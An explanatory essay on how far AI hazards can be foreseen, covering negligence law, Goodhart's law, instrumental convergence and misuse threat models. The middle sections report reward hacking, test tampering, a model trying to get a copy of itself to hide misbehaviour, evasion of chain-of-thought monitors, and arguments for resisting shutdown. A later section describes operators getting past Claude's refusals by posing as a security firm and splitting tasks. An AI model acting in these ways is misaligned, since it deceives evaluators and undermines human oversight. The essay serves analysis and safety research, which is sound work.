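# Structural features that separate foreseeable from unforeseeable AI hazards

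## What it means for an AI hazard to be foreseen

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that drive cars, write software or answer medical questions all bring hazards, which are sources or conditions that can lead to harm. Researchers described some of these hazards years before any system displayed them, while others surprised the engineers who had built the system. Once someone has described a hazard, developers can test for it and regulators can require the test. Otherwise, people usually discover the hazard when it hurts someone.

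One explanation is that whether a hazard can be foreseen depends on how it arises. On this account, people can work out in advance the hazards that follow from the goals a system's makers give it or from what an attacker wants, while hazards that come from combining the system with other software, from the number of its users, or from unexpected generalization stay hidden until they occur. Testing this explanation requires care with the word "foreseen", which most people use loosely and lawyers have argued over for more than 150 years.

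### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers settled the basic vocabulary before AI became a concern. The usual reference is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition of harm may be too narrow for AI. *Risk of What* argues for adding psychological harm, with the regulation of social media as a precedent.

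An AI system that ranks patients for surgery is a hazard whenever it runs. The harm is the injury or death of a patient. The risk may be smaller in a hospital where a surgeon reads the list each morning than in one where nobody does, although the hazard is the same.

Hazard identification is the step of risk management that lists what could go wrong, before anyone estimates how likely or how bad it is. In the ISO/IEC guide, it comes after the analyst has worked out who will use the product and how they might predictably misuse it. Somebody may later correct a wrong risk estimate, but a hazard missing from the list gets no estimate at all. The guide uses "safe" to mean protected from recognized hazards, so a product can count as safe while carrying a hazard that nobody has thought of.

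In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply the same definitions to the most capable general-purpose models and find it unclear which hazardous events developers ought to identify. They also show how easily the severity of a harm gets confused with whether its source is a hazard. Some of the work they review counts only catastrophes, with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a system with a wrongly specified goal becomes hazardous only once it reaches that threshold. Under the ISO/IEC definitions it does not, because a source of minor harm is still a hazard, though its risk is low.

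A hazard is foreseen if someone described it in a dated document before it occurred. It is foreseeable if someone could have derived it, with reasonable effort, from the information available at the time, whether or not anyone did. Whether a hazard was foreseeable is a judgment that depends on who is doing the deriving. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that nobody should expect ordinary people to predict harmful AI behaviour, because it departs from human behaviour in ways they do not anticipate. A system's creators could foresee much more, given time and resources, but they currently have the least incentive to look.

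A foreseeable hazard may go unforeseen because nobody did the work to identify it, which is the usual complaint in a negligence lawsuit. A hazard may also be foreseen without being foreseeable, as when a novelist happens to describe one that no one at the time could have derived.

### Four levels of description

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), an article on American negligence law, opens with an imagined case in which a hospital relies on an autonomous AI agent to schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. Such an agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human supervision. It wrongly gives a critical cardiac patient a low priority, and the patient dies.

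Whether anyone foresaw this death depends on how specific a forecast must be to count. A forecast can specify the class of hazard, its mechanism (the steps that lead to the harm), the particular instance, or the magnitude. Abungu does not say why the agent errs, so the mechanism below is one of several possibilities.

| Level | A forecast about the hospital agent | What a developer could do with it |
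|---|---|---|
| Class | An agent that schedules treatment may injure a patient | Have a doctor review the schedule; buy insurance |
| Mechanism | The makers told the agent to maximize completed operations; long operations lower that count, so it postpones them, urgent or not | Give it invented patient lists in which the most urgent cases take longest, and see where it puts them |
| Instance | This patient, in this hospital, next Tuesday | Move the patient up the list |
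| Magnitude | Two such deaths a year across all the hospitals that run the agent, or two hundred | Decide how much checking to pay for, or whether to release the agent at all |

After the death, a hospital manager could honestly say that everybody knew this might happen, and the agent's lead engineer could honestly say that it came as a complete surprise. They would be talking about different things, since the manager has the class of hazard in mind and the engineer has the mechanism. Nobody foresees an instance in full, so a standard that required this would make every accident unforeseen.

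Magnitude differs somewhat from the other levels because a forecaster can get it right without knowing any mechanism, as an insurer does with past claims. An engineer may also understand the mechanism exactly but be wrong by a factor of a hundred about how often it will operate.

### How negligence law handles the problem

Courts have to choose a level. Negligence law, which makes people pay for injuries they cause by carelessness, generally covers only harm the defendant could have foreseen. In *Figuring Foreseeability*, Owen (2009) defends this limit on moral grounds, arguing that it makes no sense to call an act wrong if the person who did it could not have contemplated that it might cause the harm. He also concedes that the test settles little, repeating an old complaint that "in one sense everything is foreseeable, in another sense nothing."

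The rulings he collects support the complaint. A Maryland court held that the risk of children playing with a gasoline can that lacked a childproof top was unforeseeable as a matter of law. A Wisconsin court thought it foreseeable that curious children would pour gasoline from a can while playing "gas station", though the facts differ a little, since the Maryland can carried a warning about where to store it. One federal court found that fertilizer makers could not reasonably foresee the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, but another thought an aircraft manufacturer might have foreseen that an insecure cockpit would help hijackers. Some of this variation surely arises because the courts described events at different levels of generality.

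Abungu expects lawsuits over AI agents to depend on the same choice, with plaintiffs describing the risk in general terms and defendants describing the exact chain of events. In the hospital case, the developer would argue that the error arose from an interaction between the agent's planning algorithms and the hospital's data, which no reasonable developer could have anticipated. The patient's family would presumably reply that a scheduling mistake is a plainly predictable error for a scheduling agent. The evidence could support both sides, because the developer is describing the mechanism and the family is describing the class of error.

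Which description prevails depends partly on the state. In a US negligence claim, a judge decides whether the defendant owed the injured person any care (duty). Juries usually decide whether the defendant fell short of that care (breach) and whether the carelessness and the injury are closely enough connected (proximate cause). Abungu, drawing on legal scholar Jonathan Cardi's 2011 survey of every US jurisdiction, reports that most state courts examine the particular plaintiff's injury or risk when they consider foreseeability at the duty stage. Others ask whether the injury fits a class of risk that the conduct created, and a handful reason entirely by category. A few states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, have dropped foreseeability from the duty stage.

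In *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), California's Supreme Court told judges to ask whether a category of careless conduct is likely enough to produce the kind of harm in the case, rather than whether one plaintiff's injury was foreseeable. The legal research service Alexi reproduces the passage. New York courts instead look closely at the circumstances of each case, and under that approach the hospital suit might end before a jury heard it.

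At the breach stage, the law requires fairly little detail about the harm that was foreseeable. Cardi gives the example of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

Abungu wants the duty stage to work similarly for AI agents. Courts would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it resulted from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) of the defendant's autonomous agent. The family in the hospital case would then get past the duty stage without showing that anyone could have predicted the scheduling error. Abungu argues that developers chose designs that are hard to interpret and act on their own because those designs perform better, so they should not escape liability by pointing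 to the unpredictability those choices created. Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, legal scholars whom Abungu cites, also hold that foresight of the general type of harm should be enough.

Misuse, malfunction and misalignment together cover nearly every way an agent could hurt someone, so the worry is that counting all three as foreseeable leaves nothing out. Owen takes similar reasoning to its conclusion. Everyone knows that unexpected things sometimes happen, so in a sense even the unexpected is foreseeable. A court that accepts this has in effect replaced fault with strict liability, under which people pay for whatever harm they cause. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating add that liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make anyone more careful, since people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate.

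Abungu answers the first worry by limiting the rule. It would apply only to personal injury and only at the duty stage, so a developer could still convince a jury that it had taken reasonable care or that the harm was too remote. Abungu replies to Esper and Keating that compensating victims is a goal in its own right, and that the pressure might push developers toward more transparent models.

This seems defensible as a rule about who should be held responsible for an injury, but it gives almost no help to someone trying to list hazards, because a developer who knows only that an agent might malfunction still doesn't know what to test.

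### What counts as evidence of foresight

A claim that someone foresaw a hazard needs a dated text detailed enough that a reader could have built a test from it. The date matters because people who know how something turned out tend to believe they saw it coming. The text must also be testable, because detail alone can mislead.

Abungu's own article, for example, appeared online in April 2026. If a hospital suffers exactly this death in 2027, the article will already have described it, including the cardiac patient. An engineer who had read it could have run a crude check by giving the agent one critical cardiac case and seeing where the agent placed it on the list. But an agent that errs only when the list is crowded with long operations would pass. The story describes the outcome in detail but doesn't explain the mechanism, so it is closer to a class forecast than it looks.

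Someone in 2024 might have predicted that a scheduler rewarded for completed operations would postpone long ones. An afternoon with made-up patient lists is enough to test that prediction, and if the scheduler handles the long operations properly, the prediction was wrong. If they had predicted only that AI could endanger hospital patients, no result from any hospital could prove them wrong.

Lawyers often work with vaguer evidence of foresight. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, plaintiffs can increasingly point to widely recognized categories of AI risk, such as bias, misuse or overreliance, to show that the general type of harm was foreseeable. That may satisfy a court, but it would not show that anyone had foreseen how the hazard would arise.

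A hazard can count as foreseen even if nobody ran the test, and the text that suggested the test can come from outside the developer, for example in a blog post. Whether the developer should have read the post bears on whether the hazard was foreseeable, not whether it was foreseen. Readers will sometimes disagree about whether a given sentence suggests a test, and no definition would prevent this.

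### Five origins and one hypothesis

A structural feature is a property of how a hazard arises that someone can check without knowing the hazard itself. For example, someone can find out whether a hospital's scheduling agent reads letters from outside the hospital, or how many hospitals run the same version, before knowing what might go wrong.

The phrase "structural features" is easy to confuse with "structural risk", a term from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They objected to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse, because both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm. They wanted analysts to also ask how AI changes the incentives and environment in which people act, and how existing incentives shape what people do with AI. One of their cases is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough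 to stop, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later online post, adds that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, and was not meant as a separate category.

Someone who takes the structural perspective on the Uber crash asks why the engineers were under such pressure, while someone looking for a structural feature asks the narrower question of how a car with a working detector and no automatic brake could kill a person, and whether an engineer could have foreseen this from the design. In this case, an engineer easily could have. Some of the harms that concern Zwetsloot and Dafoe can't be traced through a particular system in this way. For example, better surveillance could make nuclear forces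 easier to find and lead a frightened government to strike first, even if no AI system malfunctioned.

The entry *hazard* (2013) in Electropedia, an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, allows a hazard to be labelled by its origin or by the expected harm, though most of its examples, such as "drowning hazard", name the harm. For AI hazards, the feature of interest is the origin, and there are five kinds of origin. A hazard with any of these origins could lead the hospital agent to kill its cardiac patient.

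- An objective hazard follows from what the makers set the system to maximize, usually a proxy, which is a measurable quantity (completed operations, say) that takes the place of what they really want.
- An intent hazard follows from what an attacker wants and can reach, as when someone doctors the referral letters that the agent reads in order to move a friend up the list.
- A composition hazard arises where the system meets other software, for example when the hospital's records leave a field blank for "not yet assessed" and the agent treats the blank as "not urgent".
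- A scale hazard exists only because many people use the system, as when hundreds of hospitals run the same agent and it sends all their overflow to one surgical centre on the same morning.
- A generalization hazard arises when a system carries something from its training into situations where its makers did not expect it, as an agent might if it learned from a hospital where a separate team handled cardiac patients and so left them off the urgent list everywhere else.

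A real accident may have more than one origin, and we cannot identify its origins from the harm alone. In the hospital case, the developer in effect argues that the error came from composition, so nobody could have foreseen it.

That defence is a limited version of the hypothesis that people foresee hazards of objective and intent but not hazards of composition, scale and generalization. An analyst who knows what a system maximizes, or what a thief wants, can search for the easiest ways to get it. But when designers do their work, often nobody knows what other software the system will interact with, how many users it will eventually have, or what the model has learned from its training.

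The hypothesis is close to meaningless unless it specifies a level of description. Somebody has warned of almost every way AI might misbehave, so nearly every hazard was foreseen as a general class, but none was foreseen as a specific instance. The hypothesis is meaningful at the level of mechanism, and whether anyone foresaw a hazard's magnitude is a separate question for each origin. It fails if dated, testable descriptions precede hazards of composition, scale and generalization about as often as they precede the others, or if the objectives that developers write down keep producing mechanisms that nobody had described. Even a clean pattern would not rule out rival explanations, since hindsight bias and vague forecasts can make a hazard look foreseen when it was not.

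## Hazards that follow from a system's objective

Developers choose a system's objective before they build the system, so an analyst can look for ways to exploit an objective, such as the hospital agent's count of completed operations, before anything goes wrong. An objective also supports some less obvious predictions, because similar behaviour helps achieve many different goals and training tends to produce whatever abilities help a system score well.

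### Pushing on a proxy

Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics and policy, holds that a measure stops being good once people make it their target. How badly it fails can partly be calculated.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate schedules and wants the one that does patients the most good. She cannot observe a schedule's true value, V, but she can compute a score, U, which equals V plus an error, E. Assume V and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She picks the schedule with the highest score.

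The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and so a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.58. Because V and E have equal variance, each contributes half of any score on average. The winner's true value averages only 2.29, and the other 2.29 comes from E. If the developer could have seen V, she would have found a schedule worth about 3.24 on average.

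*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained hard toward a learned score, gives the general formula. When the true value V and the error E both average zero, a candidate with score u has an expected true value of u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)). If the error had three times the variance of the value, the expected true value would be a quarter of the score. The developer can tolerate this kind of error because searching through more schedules still finds better ones, and she can discount every score by the same fraction.

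Heavy tails change this. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which makes extreme values much more common than under a bell curve. Software errors could easily behave this way. Suppose that one schedule in 1,000 triggers a bug in the scoring program that adds between a hundred and a million points. A schedule that triggers the bug beats every schedule that doesn't. If several trigger it, the one with the largest bonus wins, whatever its merits, so the winner's true value averages 0, the same as a schedule picked at random.

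| Schedules compared | Winner's score, normal error | Winner's true value, normal error | Winner's true value, rare bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 100 schedules, the bug usually doesn't appear. With 10,000, about ten schedules trigger it, and the developer would have done much better by stopping the search sooner.

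In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error in a score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then raising the score that candidates must reach eventually brings the expected true value of those that pass back down to the average of all candidates. If the error's tail is light enough, the expected true value keeps rising without limit. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They also trace the difference to the error's tail.

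These results apply to a common way of training chatbots. A company trains a "reward model" to predict how people would rate a piece of text, then trains the chatbot to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty may not help if the reward model's error has a heavy tail. A chatbot could answer as before 99% of the time and, in the other 1%, produce text that the reward model overrates by 1,000 points. Its average score would rise by 10 although its answers were no better. The penalty would be small because, with a heavy tail, such text is not especially rare in the original chatbot's output.

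It is less clear whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sampled texts with two open-source reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. Their reassuring theorems require the errors to be independent of true quality, and they warn that the errors probably are not. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find that light tails remain fairly safe, but they also construct a heavy-tailed example in which too much optimization does harm. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, true quality did not rise steadily with the score, as it would if independent normal noise were the only problem.

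An analyst who knows only that a score is a proxy can predict that the top-scoring candidate will do worse on the real goal than its score suggests. That forecasts the class of hazard. To forecast the mechanism, the analyst has to look for ways to raise the score without achieving the goal, which can be done before any system is built. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) does this for several imagined objectives. A system rewarded for stock market profits might manipulate prices, and one rewarded for new scientific findings might falsify data.

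The magnitude is harder to foresee because it depends on the tail of the error, where events are too rare to appear in most samples. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of unsolved problems in the theory of AI agents, makes a related distinction between two kinds of imperfect measure. One is ordinary, such as height when it is the only basis for choosing basketball players. The more worrying kind works well across the usual range but breaks when a powerful optimizer leaves that range, often with little or no warning.

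### The same means for different goals

Looking for cheap points requires knowing the objective. The argument that philosophers call instrumental convergence does not, since it concerns means that would serve almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of it in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The system has a goal, and chooses actions by predicting which of them will best achieve it.
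2. For most goals, a system will achieve more if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, and controls more resources such as money or computing power.
3. The system knows enough about its own situation to work this out. It knows, for example, that people can switch it off.
4. Neither the goal itself nor the people in charge make these means cost more than they gain.

It follows that the system will tend to gather resources and avoid being shut down, whatever its goal is.

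Suppose the hospital's agent completes 40 operations a day and the hospital plans to switch it off for two weeks of maintenance. The agent would gain 560 operations by staying on. An agent with the goal of keeping the operating rooms as clean as possible would also do better by staying on, and a larger budget could help both agents.

The argument is valid or nearly so, so the disagreement is over whether its premises describe real systems. The claim about "most goals" covers all imaginable goals, but developers choose particular ones. An agent that must book one operation by five o'clock gains almost nothing from remaining active until six, whereas an agent that maximizes a running total gains a great deal. An analyst can tell which kind of goal a system has by reading its specification.

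It is also unclear how far today's models plan toward goals, which Ngo and colleagues call an important open question. They expect models to plan more over time, because planning is an efficient way to do the long tasks that developers want systems to do. A model's knowledge of its own situation is easier to test. They asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 a set of questions about AI models' design and training, and it answered 85% correctly.

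Oversight can also invalidate the argument. If the hospital's agent gets no credit for operations completed after a shutdown order, or if an attempt to stay on would certainly fail, it gains nothing by resisting. The argument is best read as a list of conditions under which a specific hazard appears. A developer could test for this hazard by putting the agent in a simulated hospital, giving it access to its own off switch, and announcing the maintenance.

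### Predicting abilities from training

A system has to be capable of exploiting its proxy before the exploit becomes a hazard. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt warned that abilities such as hacking might appear quite suddenly as models grew. He also expected deceptive behaviour to appear as models got better at planning and more aware of their surroundings.

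In early 2023 Steinhardt set out two principles behind such forecasts. The first is that if an ability would help lower a model's training loss, it will probably appear in some future model, even if current models barely show it. Training loss measures how far a model's outputs fall short of what its training calls for. Training lowers it, and larger models reach lower values in a fairly regular way. Arithmetic is one ability that helps lower the loss, because some of the text that models learn to predict contains sums, and a model that can add will predict that text better.

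The other principle is that complex heuristics tend to replace simple ones as models get larger and train on more data. For example, writing out reasoning step by step helps large models but makes small ones do worse, because they make mistakes that disrupt their later steps. Steinhardt concedes that the loss principle alone doesn't clearly predict this change. He tested both principles mainly on abilities that researchers had already seen, which is easier than predicting new ones.

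He then applied them to deception, which he defines as misleading a supervisor because it earns at least as much reward as doing the task honestly. Suppose human raters score answers from 1 to 7, giving 6 to a good honest answer, 6.5 to a deceptive answer they don't catch, and 1 to a deceptive answer they do catch. If deception succeeds with probability p, its expected score is 6.5p + 1(1 − p), which exceeds 6 only when p is above about 0.91. A model that could fool its raters 90% of the time would therefore score higher by answering honestly, but if its success rate rose to 92%, it would score higher by always deceiving them.

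In practice the change would be smoother, because some questions are easier to lie about than others. But the example shows why such a forecast can get the mechanism right without predicting when it will take effect. Deception might be absent from one generation of models and common in the next, with little warning. Steinhardt thought it more likely than not that deception and long-range planning would both lead future models to exploit their reward functions. He allowed that the loss might stop falling before then, or that other abilities might lower it instead.

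### Forecasts and what followed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the best-known early description of proxy failure in modern AI. It used the term reward hacking for a clever, easy solution that maximizes the objective as written but defeats its purpose. For example, a robot rewarded for keeping an office free of messes might disable its vision, cover the messes with something it cannot see through, or hide from people who would point out new ones.

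The prediction that a robot might learn to blind itself was detailed enough to test, since anyone could have simulated a robot that could do so and watched what it learned. Within a year, a closely matching case appeared. Ngo and colleagues recount that researchers in 2017 trained a simulated claw to grasp a ball, with human raters judging its attempts through a camera. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

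People had seen small programs game their tests before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was published in 2016. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2001 case in which digital organisms, which are simple self-copying programs, evolved to recognize when researchers were testing them and suppressed an unwanted behaviour until the test was over. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that the problem would follow machine learning into more capable systems. It named three trends that would make the problem worse: more use of reinforcement learning (training by reward), more complex environments, and more autonomy.

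All three trends continued, and so did reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, observes that developers began to encounter it as they turned to reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a set of programming problems in which an agent can cheat by writing the expected answers directly into its code or by editing the files that test it. Editing the tests is like covering a mess instead of cleaning it up. Thaman (2026) ran the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* on 13 leading models. It covers other shortcuts, such as skipping verification steps or inferring the answer from information stored near the task.

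In June 2026, this kind of cheating made it hard for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates leading AI models, to measure how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was before its release. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours that a skilled person would need) at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

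METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting the cheats as successes gave more than 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. That interval is so wide because no other attempts remained for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

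The gap between the test result (U) and the model's real skill (V) is the same problem the developer had with her schedules. Honest successes are rare on hard tasks, so cheats can make up a large share of the passes. This makes the score least informative on the tasks evaluators most want to learn about.

The 2016 forecast was right about the class of hazard seen in these results and, at least in outline, about the mechanism, since agents do tamper with whatever measures them. It gave no dates and did not describe the routes that Sol took. Probably nobody could have described those routes in 2016, because they depended on details of METR's test environment that did not yet exist.

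It also didn't indicate how often the behaviour would occur, and judging by recent figures, an objective seems to be a poor guide to that. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026 from 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The companies presumably all reward their models for passing tests, yet the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, which no one could predict from its training objective.

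The forecasts about deception have done about as well. Ngo and colleagues expected models that understood their situation to exploit flaws in their training when the models predicted that supervisors would not notice, and expected early attempts to be crude. METR found that Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR describes the bad tendencies as fairly overt, which fits the forecast that early attempts would be crude.

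This case gives less support to instrumental convergence. METR reported no systematic power-seeking by Sol and thinks OpenAI's monitoring would probably have caught it. But METR's own tests focused on what the model could do, so the lack of reported power-seeking is weak evidence that there was none.

### Where the reasoning fails

An objective determines what training will reward, but the finished model may pursue a different goal that it picked up in training. This possibility weakens forecasts of instrumental convergence more than forecasts of reward hacking or deception. A forecast of reward hacking assumes only that training reinforced tricks that earned reward, and Steinhardt's definition of deception makes no claim about what the model intends. Instrumental convergence requires a goal that the model actually plans toward.

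Steinhardt himself raised such doubts about deceptive alignment. In this scenario, a model with its own goal behaves well during training so that training doesn't change the goal, then pursues it after release. This is close to the best strategy for a perfect planner that cares about the future. Steinhardt objected that it is unclear why a model would come to maximize any reward function, and that complicated stories about the future are almost always wrong. He expected something like the scenario, but with many of the details different.

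In 2022 some researchers expected models to start hiding their reasoning in text that people could not decipher, and this expectation has held up less well. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this chain of thought for signs of trouble. It has stayed mostly readable, even though models went from about a hundred serial steps of reasoning to potentially millions. The expectation followed plausibly from the objective, because if training rewards only the final answer, nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning in plain English, and a private code might be more compact or attract fewer penalties.

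The reward hacks that appear tend to look like exaggerated human habits, such as agreeing too much, never giving up, or searching the computer for the grading file. Models learn from an enormous amount of human text before any reward training begins, and critics of the 2022 forecasts think this makes humanlike exploits far more likely than alien ones. If they are right, an analyst can derive many possible exploits from the objective, but also needs to know what the model learned before reward training to predict which will appear.

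Defenders of the forecasts reply that companies still supervise training closely, and that weaker supervision does produce many kinds of gaming. They also cite strange behaviour that reached the public, such as the 2023 Bing chatbot that tried to persuade a user that the year was still 2022. Most importantly, they say, the readable reasoning of current models is weak evidence about the conditions that worried them most, including long stretches of reinforcement learning and systems whose work humans can no longer check. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since one critic put the whole update at about one bit of evidence, enough to double the odds of the more hopeful view.

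Developers may also have helped make the forecast look wrong by heeding its warning. METR lists among OpenAI's good practices that it does not train against the chain of thought, because penalizing what a model writes there would give it an incentive to hide its intentions.

The question remains open. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. This only weakly supports the 2022 forecast, because a model can evade a monitor in plain English by leaving out the incriminating step.

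A harder problem is that some forecasts of this type are becoming difficult to refute. Ngo and colleagues argue that penalizing the misbehaviour people catch also rewards the misbehaviour they miss. METR accordingly says that it could become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, since they might have learned to evade detection. The reasoning is sensible, but outsiders cannot test a forecast if both more and less misbehaviour count in its favour. METR thinks that telling a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide.

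## Hazards that follow from an attacker's intent

Developers write down a system's objective, but they have no list of what attackers want. Analysts can still predict a good deal because attackers' aims are old. People committed fraud, spied on rivals, sabotaged equipment and spread propaganda long before computers existed. A new tool rarely gives them a new motive, and mostly changes what an attack costs, how much skill it takes and how many victims one attacker can reach.

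### Building a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can reach and the steps they would take to reach it. Analysts often add the payoff, since most attackers give up on attacks that cost more than they earn. The following invented example is set in the hospital with the scheduling agent.

- The actor is a small criminal gang with no medical or technical training.
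- Its aim is money.
- It has access to a stolen copy of the hospital's waiting list, with email addresses.
- The steps are to look up each patient, write a message in the hospital's style asking for a deposit to hold the date of the operation, answer any questions, and collect the payment.
- The payoff is whatever the patient sends, less the cost of the work.

If p is the chance that the scam succeeds with each patient the gang writes to, G is what a success yields and c is the cost per patient, the gang expects to make p × G − c from each patient. The scam makes money when G is greater than c/p. Suppose p is 1%. If a gang member spends an hour on each patient, at a cost of $20, G has to exceed $20/0.01, or $2,000. If a language model does the same work for $0.20, the threshold falls to $20.

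Suppose the gang could take more than $2,000 each from 100 of the 10,000 people on the list, and between $20 and $2,000 each from another 8,000. At a cost of $20 per target, the gang writes only to the first 100, spends $2,000 and expects one victim. At $0.20 per target, it writes to all 8,100, spends $1,620 and expects 81. An analyst can identify the 8,000 newly exposed patients before anyone sends a message, because they are the people with between $20 and $2,000 to lose.

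The language model doesn't have to write well, because at $0.20 per target the success rate could drop from 1% to 0.01% before the threshold climbed back to $2,000. The estimate of 81 victims is much less certain, since patients warn each other and banks notice a run of similar payments, which could lower the success rate. If the rate fell to 0.1%, the threshold would rise to $200 and the gang could expect at most eight victims.

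A developer could test for this threat by giving a language model an invented waiting list, asking it to write 500 deposit requests, and seeing whether it refuses. The developer could then ask for them one at a time, with an innocent explanation. This would take an afternoon, but according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Many hazards that follow from an attacker's intent are probably foreseeable but unforeseen.

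### A forecast from 2018

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues applied similar reasoning to fraud, hacking, physical attacks and politics, considering only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They argued that attackers usually have to choose between scale and effectiveness. Spear phishing, which uses messages tailored to one victim, works better than mass emails but takes skilled labour. If AI did some of that labour, more people could carry out such attacks, and attackers would become less choosy about their targets. Brundage, Avin and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, so these claims were forecasts.

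The best-known case since then became public in November 2025, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

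The campaign closely fits the five parts of a threat model. The actor and aim were familiar: a state seeking intelligence. For access, the operators relied mostly on free, widely available security-testing tools, plus Claude. To get past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, they claimed to work for legitimate security firms and split the attack into small tasks that each looked routine. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

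Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. If human labour was the main expense, this would cut the cost per target by a factor of five to ten, far less than the hundredfold drop in the waiting-list scam. The real saving was presumably smaller, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. This account comes from Anthropic, which could see only what the group did with Claude.

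Later cases look more like the scam. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports the same way of working in every class of attacker its investigators examined, including lone individuals. One French-speaking criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys left in the code. Doing this by hand would not be worthwhile, since most apps contain nothing worth stealing. This is what Brundage and colleagues meant by attackers becoming less choosy.

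Their other scenarios have fared unevenly.

| Scenario in 2018 | What followed | Level the forecast reached |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps altering malicious software until security tools miss it | A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents rebuild its software whenever a security product detected it | Mechanism |
| AI automates hacking, alone or alongside people | The 2025 espionage campaign | Class, and part of the mechanism |
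| An outsider copies a model by sending it many questions | Anthropic reports illicit attempts to train other models on Claude's answers | Class, and the mechanism in outline |
| A state automates surveillance to suppress dissent | Anthropic found people using Claude for systems that identify and monitor dissidents | Class |
| A cleaning robot carries a bomb to a finance minister | Nothing similar so far | None yet |

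The forecast in the first row is the most impressive, because a security engineer could have built a test from it in 2018. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that anyone could upload a file to VirusTotal, a Google service, and see which of more than 60 security tools flagged it. An attacker's AI could use those results to improve the next version. The forecast was easier to make because researchers had already trained a program to alter malicious software until it got past a detector.

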